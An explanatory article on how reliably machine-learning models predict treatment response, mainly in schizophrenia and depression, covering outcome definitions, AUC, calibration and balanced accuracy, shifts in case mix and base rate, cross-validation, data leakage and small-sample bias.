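# How reliably machine learning predicts treatment response in new groups of patients

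## What a treatment-response model predicts and how its accuracy is measured

A treatment-response model uses information collected before treatment to estimate the probability that a patient will improve by a defined amount. Researchers fit the model to data from past patients whose outcomes they know. They increasingly use machine learning, in which a computer searches the data for the combination of variables that best predicts the outcome.

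Such models would help most where doctors now choose treatments by trial and error, as they largely do in psychiatry. Up to 30% of people in a first episode of schizophrenia, and more than half of those who relapse, do not improve enough on antipsychotic drugs, according to Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. A reliable forecast could spare some of them months on the wrong drug. For example, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, suggest that a clinician might start clozapine, the only drug that works in treatment-resistant psychosis, earlier in a patient who is unlikely to respond to anything else.

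Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that very few are in routine use. This is partly because a model often appears very accurate on the patients used to develop it and much less accurate on others. The size of the drop depends on who the new patients are, what the researchers chose to predict and which measure of accuracy they report.

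### From patient data to a probability

Chekroud and colleagues, for example, built a model using data from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia, which had enrolled 1,962 patients. They could train it only on the 1,513 patients who had symptom scores both at the start and after four weeks.

The researchers started with everything the trials had recorded before treatment for more than 80% of patients. These baseline predictors were age and other demographic details, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, movement disorder scales, and blood and urine tests. The researchers then added the treatment each patient received and terms that let a predictor's effect differ between drug and placebo, for a total of 217 variables. The outcome was whether the patient was in remission at week four.

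Next came the algorithm. In logistic regression, the standard method for a yes-or-no outcome, each predictor x gets a weight b, and the weighted sum gives the probability of remission p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₁₇x₂₁₇

With 217 weights to set and only a few hundred patients in each trial, plain regression will overfit, meaning it will learn chance patterns that do not recur in other data. Chekroud and colleagues therefore used the elastic net, a version of regression that penalizes large weights, which shrinks most of them and can set many to zero. One setting controls the overall strength of the penalty, and another controls the balance between shrinking weights and setting them to zero. The researchers tried 400 combinations of these settings and kept the best.

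For a new patient, the finished model uses baseline values to calculate the probability of remission on the drug, say 45%. This probability doesn't show how much the drug will help, because the patient might have had the same chance of remission without it.

The data for such models come mainly from randomised trials and routine clinical records. In a trial, treatment is assigned at random, trained raters score everyone on the same scale at the same visits, and entry criteria exclude many patients. *How Outcome Prediction Could Aid Clinical Practice* (Clift, 2025) describes large "real world" cohorts as a common basis for prediction tools. Clinical records cover many more people, who are more like the patients a clinic will see. But the doctor chooses the treatment, often because of how ill the patient is, and symptom scores exist only for the visits at which somebody took them.

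### "Response" is a choice

Chekroud and colleagues derived remission at four weeks and three other outcomes from the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the most widely used rating scale in schizophrenia research. After an interview, a clinician scores 30 items, such as delusions, hallucinations and blunted emotion, from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). The total runs from 30, for a person with no symptoms, to 210.

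Because the lowest possible score is 30, a percentage change is correct only if 30 is first subtracted from the starting score. A patient who goes from 94 points to 62 has lost 32 points, which is 34% of the raw score but 50% of the 64 points that stood for symptoms. Under a rule that counts a 50% reduction as response, this patient is a responder, but would be classed as a non-responder if the 30 were not subtracted. *Is the PANSS used correctly?* (Obermeier, Schennach-Wolff and colleagues, 2011) reviewed articles in leading psychiatric journals and found that at least 24 of the 39 that used percentage changes had not subtracted the 30. Few of the articles explained their method, so the reviewers had to write to most of the authors to ask.

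Two of the four outcomes apply a cutoff to this percentage, one requiring a reduction of at least 25% and the other at least 50%. On a simpler scale that records the clinician's overall impression, a 25% reduction corresponds roughly to "minimally improved" and a 50% reduction to "much improved". Coutts and colleagues used the lower cutoff because higher ones are often too strict for people who have been ill for years. A third outcome is the percentage change itself.

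The remaining outcome is remission. *Statistical validation of the criteria for symptom remission in schizophrenia* describes the criteria that Andreasen and colleagues proposed in 2005, which require a patient to score 3 (mild) or lower on each of eight core PANSS items for at least six months. Prediction studies usually drop the six-month requirement. Coutts and colleagues said they did this, and a four-week trial is too short to apply it.

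The choice among these outcomes changes which patients count as successes. The table gives Chekroud and colleagues' figures for two of the five trials and for all five combined.

| Outcome at four weeks | Adults, first episode (321) | Teenagers (182) | All five trials (1,513) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANSS reduction of at least 25% | 82.2% | 25.8% | 54.0% |
| PANSS reduction of at least 50% | 37.1% | 6.6% | 20.3% |
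| Remission criteria met | 47.4% | 31.9% | 34.2% |
| Average change in PANSS total | −44.1% | −13.7% | −28.8% |

Among the teenagers, 58 were in remission but only 47 had improved by at least 25%, the most lenient definition of response, so at least 11 were in remission without counting as responders. This can happen because remission depends on how severe symptoms are at the end, while response depends on how much they have changed. A patient who starts with fairly low scores on the eight items can meet the remission criteria after improving very little. A very ill patient can also improve by half and still have marked symptoms, so *Defining response, remission and recovery in schizophrenia* (2020) defines response as meaningful improvement whether or not symptoms remain.

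In depression, response usually means a 50% reduction in the total score on a rating scale, commonly the Hamilton scale or the Montgomery–Åsberg scale. *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data*, a machine-learning study, explains that its researchers preferred response to remission because severely depressed patients are less likely to reach remission, whereas the chance of a 50% reduction does not depend on initial severity. A model that predicts remission can therefore score well partly by identifying patients who were less ill at the start.

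Even so, the cutoff is a convention. *Impact of chosen cutoff on response rate differences* describes a critic's example in which every patient on the drug improves by 50% and every patient on placebo by 49%. With a 50% cutoff, the response rates are 100% and 0%, though the two groups improved almost equally. Some researchers also use a different cutoff. A trial of psychotherapy on a climbing wall, *WISE-Therapy (What’s Important: Schedule and Engage) and bouldering psychotherapy for depression*, used 46%, and its report notes that cutoffs for remission on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale range from 7 to 12 points. Two models described as predicting "response" in depression may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

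### Homogeneous and heterogeneous samples

Patients in a homogeneous sample are alike in diagnosis, illness stage, setting or treatment, usually because the study had strict entry criteria. Patients in a heterogeneous sample differ widely in these respects. A sample's case mix is the distribution of its patients' characteristics, and its base rate is the share of patients who have the outcome.

No sample is homogeneous in every respect, so calling one "heterogeneous" means little without saying how its patients differ. The five trials above all required the same diagnosis, used the same scale and measured the outcome in the same week of treatment. But one enrolled teenagers, one older adults and one people in their first episode, and the patients came from 194 sites on four continents. Each trial is fairly uniform, while the pool of five is mixed in most respects other than diagnosis.

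Patients who share a diagnostic label can differ in many ways. For example, Coutts and colleagues used one sample from an American trial in established schizophrenia and another from a European trial in first-episode psychosis.

| | Established schizophrenia (594) | First episode (323) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 41.3 | 26.0 |
| Average PANSS total at baseline | 75.7 | 88.9 |
| Also had depression | 25.9% | 6.8% |
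| White | 64.6% | 95.7% |
| In remission at three months | 30.5% | 67.8% |

The samples also differed in treatment. Some patients in the American sample took perphenazine or risperidone, neither of which is listed for the European sample, which included haloperidol and amisulpride instead. Site matters because hospitals differ in whom they admit and how they care for them. Patients can also differ within one hospital. *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* compared research participants with everyday inpatients from the same treatment centre. Studies can also differ in which scale they use, when they measure response, and whether they correct the PANSS percentage.

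### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients with schizophrenia start treatment and 340 remit, which is about the rate in the five trials combined. A hypothetical model gives each patient a probability of remission, and the clinic predicts remission for everyone whose probability is above a set threshold.

| | Remitted | Did not remit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted remission | 204 | 198 | 402 |
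| Model predicted no remission | 136 | 462 | 598 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of remitters whom the model correctly identified (204 of 340, or 60%). Specificity is the share of non-remitters whom it correctly identified (462 of 660, or 70%). Plain accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right (666 of 1,000, or 66.6%).

A rule that predicts "no remission" for everyone would be right about all 660 non-remitters, so its accuracy would be 66%. The model's predictions do carry information about patients, yet it classifies only six more patients per thousand correctly than this rule does. The rule's accuracy rises as the outcome becomes rarer. In the teenage trial, where only 12 of 182 patients had a 50% reduction, predicting failure for everyone would have been 93% accurate.

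Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage. The model scores (60% + 70%) / 2 = 65%. The empty rule has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing at any base rate. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful for comparing samples with different remission rates, and Chekroud and colleagues chose it to compare their trials.

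Balanced accuracy is the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on another scale, so it shares that index's weakness. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that the Youden index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

All these figures depend on the threshold. If the clinic lowers it, the model identifies more remitters but also wrongly predicts remission for more non-remitters. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is calculated by pairing every remitter with every non-remitter, which here makes 340 × 660 = 224,400 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the remitter has the higher predicted probability of remission, with ties counting half. A model that ranks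 patients at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If the invented model gave only "yes" or "no" predictions, its AUC would be 0.65, the same as its balanced accuracy. The AUC would be higher if the model also ranked patients correctly within the "yes" and "no" groups.

Because the AUC depends only on rank, it does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are right. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. A patient who is told a probability of remission also needs the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 45% probability, about 45 in 100 remit. The crudest check of calibration compares the predicted and observed totals. Suppose a model predicts 680 remissions among the 1,000 patients, because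 it was trained on a first-episode sample in which two thirds remitted, but only 340 occur. Its probabilities are on average twice as high as they should be, even if it ranks the patients well. Probabilities can also be too extreme, that is, too high for patients at the top of the ranking and too low for those at the bottom, which Collins and colleagues describe as typical of overfitting.

### Which patients the test uses

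Any of these measures will flatter a model if researchers calculate it on the patients who supplied the weights. There are two main remedies.

In cross-validation, researchers split one dataset into parts, often ten. They fit the model on all but one part and test it on the part left out. They repeat this until each part has been used once for testing, then average the results.

In external validation, researchers test a finished model, unchanged, on patients from a different dataset. When those patients come from a different population or setting, the test measures the model's transportability, which is how well it maintains its performance there.

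Authors often blur this difference by describing a randomly held-out part of their own data as "independent". Collins and colleagues call this a misnomer because the patients, though different people, come from the same source.

Researchers with data from several trials can also use leave-one-trial-out validation, in which they fit the model on all the trials but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each trial has been left out once. This works like ordinary cross-validation, except that the patients in each test come from a trial that was not used to fit the model.

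## Theory and simulation: why accuracy changes with the patients

New patients can differ from the training patients in their case mix, their base rate, or how their characteristics relate to the outcome. These differences usually occur together, but it helps to consider them separately because they affect the accuracy figures differently.

| What differs in the new sample | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
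| Case mix only: each kind of patient responds as often as before, but some kinds are more common | Higher if patients vary more, lower if they vary less | Unchanged, if the model was right for every kind of patient |
| Base rate only: responders and non-responders each look as they did before, but their proportions differ | Unchanged | Probabilities all too high or all too low |
| Relation: a predictor has a weaker, stronger or reversed link with the outcome | Usually lower | Usually wrong |

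Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the entries for case mix and base rate follow from what the two measures compare. The AUC compares the predictors of responders with those of non-responders, so it doesn't change if responders become rarer but the predictors within each group stay the same. Calibration compares a predicted probability with the share of patients given that probability who respond. Enrolling more patients of one kind doesn't change how often that kind responds, so a correct probability stays correct.

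### Case mix: how a correct model can look worse

Suppose that the model's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve among responders and another among non-responders, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. Draw one patient from each group. The difference between their scores is also normal, with an average of μ₁ − μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ√2, because the two variances add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

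AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and d is the separation between responders and non-responders in standard deviations. The AUC is Φ(1.06) = 0.86 when d = 1.5 and Φ(0.57) = 0.71 when d = 0.8.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012) show in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* that, under the same assumptions, the weight b that logistic regression gives a predictor equals (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², so d = σb. The AUC therefore depends equally on how strongly the predictor is linked to the outcome and how widely patients differ on it.

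Suppose each extra point on a hypothetical severity scale adds 0.1 to the log-odds of response. In a mixed sample with a standard deviation of 15 points, d is 1.5 and the AUC is 0.86. In a trial that admits only patients with similar scores, the standard deviation might be 8 points, which makes d 0.8 and the AUC 0.71. Each point still adds 0.1 to the log-odds, and a patient with a predicted probability of 45% still has a 45% chance of responding. The AUC is lower because the trial has fewer pairs of patients who are easy to tell apart. Real samples differ in spread by nearly this much. In the trials that Chekroud and colleagues used, the standard deviation of the baseline PANSS total was 14.3 points among first-episode adults and 8.8 among older adults.

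Real scores are never exactly normal. Austin and Steyerberg tested the formula on predictions of death within 30 days for 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario hospitals. A model with more than 30 predictors had an AUC of 0.853, and the formula gave 0.855. For age alone, the AUC was 0.759 and the formula gave 0.790, or 0.760 in a version that lets the two groups have different spreads. In their simulations with normally distributed predictors, the formula worked very well until the AUC reached 0.8 to 0.9. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse, to estimate from a published AUC how much patients' risks differ.

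A model's AUC can depend on how much patients vary, even if the base rate stays the same. In van Amsterdam's simulation of a prognostic model, two of the settings have the same average probability of the outcome, one third, but patients in one are more alike. With the values chosen for the simulation, a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUC of about 0.65 in the more varied setting and 0.61 in the less varied one.

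The AUC can also stay the same while the model gets worse. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with a single predictor, which had a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 3. Its AUC was 0.92. They then tested it on two new populations:

- Patients were more alike (standard deviation 0.75) and the true weight was still 3. The AUC fell to 0.88, though nothing was wrong with the model.
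- Patients were more varied (standard deviation 1.5) but the true weight was only 2. The AUC stayed at 0.92. Had the model's weight still been right, it would have been 0.96.

Relying on the AUC alone would have raised concern about the wrong population. A published statistical test that uses the AUC to judge whether two samples are alike has the same problem. It gave a warning in 18% to 39% of runs when the model was still right, and in no more than 3% when it was wrong.

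To tell such cases apart, Nieboer and colleagues used a benchmark from earlier work by Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg. The benchmark is the AUC that the model would have in the new sample if its predicted probabilities were exactly right there. It is calculated by drawing an artificial outcome for each new patient from their predicted probability, then computing the AUC on these outcomes. Nieboer and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, motor response and pupil reaction. The model's AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other datasets.

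Two of these datasets had almost the same AUC, 0.68 and 0.69, but for different reasons. In the first, the benchmark was 0.69, so the small drop in AUC came from a narrower range of patients. In the second, the benchmark was 0.77 because the patients varied more than the training patients, and the model fell well short of it because its weights were wrong for these patients. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes another way to separate the two causes.

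Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, suggest measuring how much the patients differ before interpreting the model's accuracy. They fit a second model, the "membership model", which predicts from a patient's predictors and outcome whether the patient came from the development or the validation sample. If its AUC is near 0.5, the samples are practically interchangeable. Good accuracy in the validation sample then shows that the prediction model is reproducible, which is a much weaker finding than that it is transportable. They also compare the average and the spread of the prediction model's log-odds in the two samples. A wider spread should raise the prediction model's AUC, and a different average means that the model predicts a different base rate.

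Their example is a model that estimates whether a patient has a blood clot in a leg vein.

| Sample | Patients | Had a clot | AUC of membership model | AUC of clot model | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | | 0.79 | |
| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | Too high |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | About right on average |
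| Validation 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | Too low |

The patients in the first validation sample were almost indistinguishable from the development patients, so this validation barely tested transportability. The patients in the other two samples were more varied, and the AUC rose in both, as expected. The model ranked patients best in the secondary care sample, but its predicted probabilities were also least accurate there. The true odds of a clot were on average about 1.9 times the predicted odds. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks some predictor that matters in secondary care.

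The result that a treatment-response model stays calibrated when the case mix changes depends on two conditions. The model has to be accurate for every kind of patient, not only on average, and the training sample has to have included every kind of patient in the new group. A model trained only on adults in their first episode, for example, has no data on how being 14 affects the outcome. A model with 217 predictors that was trained on a few hundred patients is also unlikely to be accurate for all of them, and a new case mix may include more of the kinds of patients for whom its predictions are wrong.

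### Base rate: when 80% should be 23%

In the schizophrenia trials, PANSS scores fell by at least 25% in 82.2% of first-episode adults but only 25.8% of teenagers. If this were the only difference between the two groups, teenage responders would have the same baseline data as adult responders, and teenage non-responders the same as adult non-responders.

By Bayes' rule, a patient's log-odds of response are the sum of two terms. One is the log-odds of response in the whole sample. The other depends on how much more common the patient's baseline data are among responders than among non-responders, and this would be the same in both trials. To move a prediction from the adults to the teenagers, one therefore only has to shift it by the difference between the two base rates in log-odds:

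1. First-episode adults: log(0.822/0.178) = 1.53
2. Teenagers: log(0.258/0.742) = −1.06
3. Shift: −1.06 − 1.53 = −2.59
4. A patient with a predicted 80%: log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39
5. The same patient among the teenagers: 1.39 − 2.59 = −1.20, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.20) = 23%

The same shift turns a predicted 50% into 7% and a predicted 95% into 59%. Every patient's log-odds change by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUC do not change.

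Balanced accuracy also stays the same if the clinic applies the same cutoff to the same scores. But the chance that a patient predicted to respond will actually do so changes a great deal. If a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, its predictions of response would be correct 90% of the time among the first-episode adults but only 41% of the time among the teenagers.

Whether a real model needs this correction depends on why the base rates differ. The teenagers differed from the first-episode adults in age and also started with lower symptom scores (average PANSS total 90.0 against 103.0). If a model's predictors account for the lower response rate, it already gives teenagers low probabilities, and shifting them again would count the same difference twice. The correction should cover only the part of the gap that the predictors don't explain.

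Van Amsterdam distinguishes between diagnosis and prognosis. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms used to predict it, so a clinic with more cases may simply see more of the same sort of sick patient, and it is plausible that only the base rate changes. In prognosis, which includes predicting treatment response, the predictors come before the outcome. The mix of predictors is then what usually changes between clinics, so the AUC should be unstable and calibration fairly stable.

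To test this, van Amsterdam used 1,170 external validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the change in AUC between the original study and the validation was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the dataset had no figures on calibration, so that half of the prediction remains untested. Many diagnostic models also include age, which is not caused by disease, so the two categories are not cleanly separate.

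Prognostic models can certainly lose their calibration and keep their AUC. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model for the risk of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUC was 0.708 in the development patients and 0.718 in 100 new ones, of whom a smaller share had the complication. But the predicted odds in the new group were on average nearly three times too high. (With only 100 patients, the AUC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83, so "unchanged" is a generous description.)

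If a model's AUC and calibration are both unchanged in a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the hospital's patients are similar to the original ones. Van Amsterdam argues that a change in only one of the two, as the theory predicts, is better evidence that the model is robust.

### When predictors work differently in different patients

Homogeneous samples have so far looked like a handicap, because patients who are alike are hard to rank. But a model could also be more accurate when its patients are alike, because predictors may work differently in different kinds of patient. Schnack and Kahn (2016) turned this idea into a formula in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*.

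Their subject was diagnosis: telling people with schizophrenia from healthy people by a brain scan. A linear model multiplies each feature of the scan, such as the volume of a brain region, by a weight and adds up the results. If patients and healthy people are equally numerous, and their scores follow normal curves d standard deviations apart, the best cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d/2 from the cutoff, and the share of people on the correct side is

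accuracy = Φ(d/2)

This is the same d as in the formula for the AUC. With d = 2, the accuracy is Φ(1) = 84% and the AUC is 0.92.

The paper's supplement, *Derivation of the heterogeneous sample model*, starts from two homogeneous samples. Each has A informative features, meaning features that differ between patients and healthy people. A fraction f of these is informative in both samples, and the rest in only one. For simplicity, every informative feature differs by the same amount Δ, has independent noise with standard deviation s, and gets a weight of 1.

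When a model is tested on the sample it comes from, each of its A features adds Δ to the gap between the average scores, so the gap is AΔ. Independent noise adds up more slowly, to s√A. Dividing the gap by the noise gives d = √A × Δ/s.

When we apply this model to the other sample, only the shared features still separate patients from healthy people, so the gap shrinks to fAΔ. The model still adds in the remaining features, which are useless there, so the noise stays at s√A. The separation therefore falls to f × d.

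Finally, a model can be trained on both samples together. Shared features keep a weight of 1. A feature that is informative in only one sample helps with half of the people, so its weight drops to ½. In either sample, the gap comes from fA shared features at full weight and (1 − f)A specific ones at half weight, which makes AΔ(1 + f)/2. Both sets of specific features add noise, but halving a feature's weight cuts its contribution to the variance to a quarter, so the total variance is s²A(1 + f)/2. Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives a separation of √((1 + f)/2) × d.

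The table shows this calculation for d = 2 and f = 0.5. The last row uses the supplement's more general formula for a third sample, which shares only the common half of the features with the other samples.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | The same sample | 2.00 | 84% | 0.92 |
| One sample | The other sample | 1.00 | 69% | 0.76 |
| Both samples | Either of them | 1.73 | 81% | 0.89 |
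| Both samples | A third sample | 1.15 | 72% | 0.79 |

Training on both samples instead of one lowers accuracy by three points in the original sample and raises it by twelve in the other. The benefit is mostly limited to patients of the kinds in the training data. In the third sample, the model trained on both is only three points more accurate than a model trained on one. As more groups were added to the training data, the model would rely less on features peculiar to any one of them, and its accuracy in a new group would keep rising, but with these numbers it would never exceed 76%.

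Transfer can be even worse if a feature's relationship to the outcome reverses between samples. The supplement mentions a part of the cortex that is too thin in some patients and too thick in others. The fraction f then generalizes to the cosine of the angle between two models' sets of weights, which measures their agreement and can be negative. A model applied to a sample with f = −0.5 would be right only 31% of the time.

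Poorer measurement in the new sample can produce the same loss without any change in the illness. Doubling the noise halves the separation, just as f = 0.5 does. Unreliable labels also reduce the measured accuracy. Schnack and Kahn estimate it as κ × true accuracy + (1 − κ)/2, where κ is the agreement between clinicians beyond chance. They cite κ values around 0.5 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. With κ at 0.5, a model with a true accuracy of 84% would appear to be 67% accurate.

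### Accuracy and sample size in the brain-scan studies

Schnack and Kahn developed the formula to explain a pattern in published studies, which reported accuracies between 63% and 97%. The best small studies reached 90% or more. Above 50 people per group, the highest accuracy fell steadily, and above 150 per group it was below 70%. Schnack and Kahn argue that a small study can recruit patients who are similar to each other, while a large one has to relax its entry criteria and recruit from further away.

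They drew a curve through these data by assuming that samples are homogeneous up to 50 people per group, and that larger samples combine several such groups that share no informative features (f = 0). The curve gives an accuracy of 84% at 50 people per group and 69% at 200. They call the fit descriptive and did not estimate the values statistically. Setting f = 0 is an extreme choice. If the groups shared half of their informative features, the curve would never drop below 76%, however large the sample.

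Tests in independent samples are more direct evidence, but few exist. When researchers applied the models to new people, accuracy fell by more than ten points in two smaller studies and by one point in the largest, which had 120 people per group. Schnack and Kahn used such losses to estimate f at about 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for the large one. But in other small studies, accuracy was higher in the new sample than in the original one, probably by luck.

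A study by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues gives an example of an unshared feature. Older antipsychotics affect a part of the brain called the striatum, and half of the training patients took them, compared with only 8% of the second sample. Removing the striatum from the model lowered its accuracy by four points in the training sample but hardly changed it in the second, so the model had partly learned to recognise the medication. Another version used only the tenth of the features with the largest weights, which raised the cross-validated accuracy to 86.8% but left it at 69.1% in the second sample.

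Publication bias could produce much of the same pattern. Observed accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true accuracy and N the number of people. If p is 80%, observed accuracy will usually fall between 69% and 91% in a study of 50 people, and between 74% and 86% in a study of 200. If researchers publish high figures and not low ones, small studies will look more accurate even if every sample is equally mixed, as Schnack and Kahn acknowledge.

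Luck and selective publication probably don't fully explain the high accuracies reported in small studies. If the true accuracy were 70% everywhere, a study of 50 people would report 90% only if its estimate were three standard errors too high. But overfitting is also easier in small samples, and it too raises reported accuracy. Measuring how much homogeneity contributes would require holding the number of patients fixed and varying only how similar they are.

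In the supplement's simulations, each of 140 runs created 200 patients and 200 healthy people, divided into eight subgroups in which different features were informative. The weights of a model trained on everyone correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with the average weights of eight separate models. This supports the step in which a specific feature's weight drops to ½, but it doesn't show whether real patients fall into such groups.

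### From diagnosis to treatment response

Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for treatment response, including that the pooled samples are equally large. If one group supplies 90% of the patients and the weights follow these shares, the same calculation (with d = 2 and f = 0.5) gives an accuracy of 84% for the majority and 72% for the minority. A pooled dataset can thus combine different groups of patients and still produce a model that mainly fits its largest trial.

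The formula also treats the weights as known exactly. Real weights are estimated from a limited number of patients, and pooling two trials doubles that number. Mixing samples may therefore lower accuracy in the original trial by less than three points, or even raise it. The formula covers only linear models. A more flexible algorithm could learn that a predictor matters in one subgroup and not in another, if the data identify each patient's subgroup, but it would need more patients and overfit more easily.

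The largest extrapolation is from diagnosis to treatment response. The brain-scan studies compared ill people with healthy ones, but responders and non-responders have the same illness, and a cutoff can put patients who improved almost equally into different groups. Schnack and Kahn expect the brain patterns that predict outcome to be subtler, and say that finding them will take large samples.

If the separation were 0.8 instead of 2, with f still 0.5, a model would be 66% accurate in its original sample, 58% in the other sample and 64% after training on both. In a trial of 182 patients, the size of the teenage one, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 3.5 percentage points. A single trial of that size could not reveal the 2-point drop from mixing the samples, and even the 8-point drop on transfer would be hard to distinguish from chance.

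## Studies within one dataset: what cross-validation can show

Few psychiatric prediction models have been tested on patients from outside the dataset used to develop them. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models. Three quarters had been tested within their development dataset, but only a fifth had been tested on independent patients. Cross-validation is one of the better internal tests when done properly, but Meehan and colleagues judged it adequate for only 25 of the 110 models tested that way.

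### Nested and repeated cross-validation

Researchers building a model have to choose its settings as well as fit its weights. Chekroud and colleagues, for example, compared 400 combinations of penalty settings. If researchers cross-validate every combination and report the best result, that result overestimates the model's performance. Some settings do well on these particular patients by luck, and the same patients' data are used both to choose the settings and to evaluate them.

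Nested cross-validation uses different patients for the two jobs. Suppose there are 100 patients and 10 candidate settings:

1. Split the patients at random into five outer folds of 20.
2. Put one outer fold away and work only with the other 80 patients.
3. Split these 80 into five inner folds of 16. For each setting, fit the model on 64 patients, test it on the remaining 16, and rotate until each inner fold has been the test set once.
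4. Take the setting with the best average, refit the model on all 80 patients, and test it once on the 20 who were put away.
5. Do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five results.

This requires fitting 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 models. The average describes the procedure as a whole, because the five outer models may well have different settings. The model a clinic would use is fitted afterwards to all 100 patients, which leaves no patients to test it on.

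In repeated cross-validation, researchers repeat the whole procedure with new random splits, perhaps ten times, and average the results, so the estimate depends less on any one split. Repetition doesn't add patients, so ten rounds on 100 people still test the model on only 100 people.

### How information leaks into the test

Anything researchers learn from the data has to be learned again inside each training set. Otherwise the test patients influence the model they are used to test, which is called information leakage or data leakage.

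Filling in missing values is a mild example. If researchers replace a missing blood result with the average of all 100 patients, the test patients have contributed to that average. This usually does little harm, unless the method for filling gaps also uses the outcome. Choosing which variables (or "features") to keep does use the outcome, and doing it with all 100 patients can make a model look accurate even when the data are pure noise.

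If we toss a coin 1,000 times for each of 20 patients, 10 of whom responded, and use the tosses as features, any one feature will typically match the outcome in about 10 patients. The probability that a given feature matches in 17 or more patients is 0.13%, but the probability that at least one of the 1,000 does is 72%.

Suppose a researcher finds such a feature using all 20 patients, keeps only that one, and then runs five-fold cross-validation. Each training set has 16 patients, and the feature agrees with the outcome in at least 13 of them. So the model learns the same rule every time ("heads means response") and gets 17 of the 20 test predictions right. The cross-validated accuracy is 85%, but the accuracy in new patients would be 50%.

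If the researcher instead picks the best feature separately in each training set of 16, the coin tosses of the other four patients don't affect the choice, so the expected accuracy is 50%, as it should be.

Real datasets offer more opportunities than this one, because a single brain scan can supply tens of thousands of features. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, checked the studies in a meta-analysis of treatment outcome in depression. Researchers in at least 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and 5 of the clinical-data studies (38%) appeared to have picked variables that differed between responders and non-responders, then trained and tested a model on the same patients. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (2026), a review of diagnostic models,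 describes the same mistake as frequent in its field.

Van de Mortel and van Wingen then recalculated the averages without the suspect studies. The meta-analysis had used the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, which fell from 2.53 to 2.02 for brain scans and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical data. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, balanced accuracy fell from 78% to 73% for brain scans and from 69% to 66% for clinical data. The removed studies may have differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. Many of the remaining brain-scan studies were small.

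### Why small studies report high accuracy

Even without leakage, a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 65%, the standard error of the measured accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/N), is 6.7 percentage points with 50 test patients and 2.1 with 500. The measured accuracy will usually fall between 52% and 78% with 50 patients and between 61% and 69% with 500.

When teams publish only their better results, this scatter makes the published figures too high on average. Suppose many teams test such a model on 50 patients each and only those who reach 70% publish. About a quarter of the teams would publish, and their average would be about 73%. With 500 patients each, only about one team in a hundred would reach 70%. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* (2026) likewise argues that, in research linking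 brain scans to behaviour, estimates from small samples would average out to the truth if researchers reported all of them.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, tested how far scatter alone can shift measured accuracy. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half with depression and half healthy. A model trained on most of these people told the two groups apart with 61% accuracy. In an earlier competition on the same data, 49 teams had reached 60% to 65%, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

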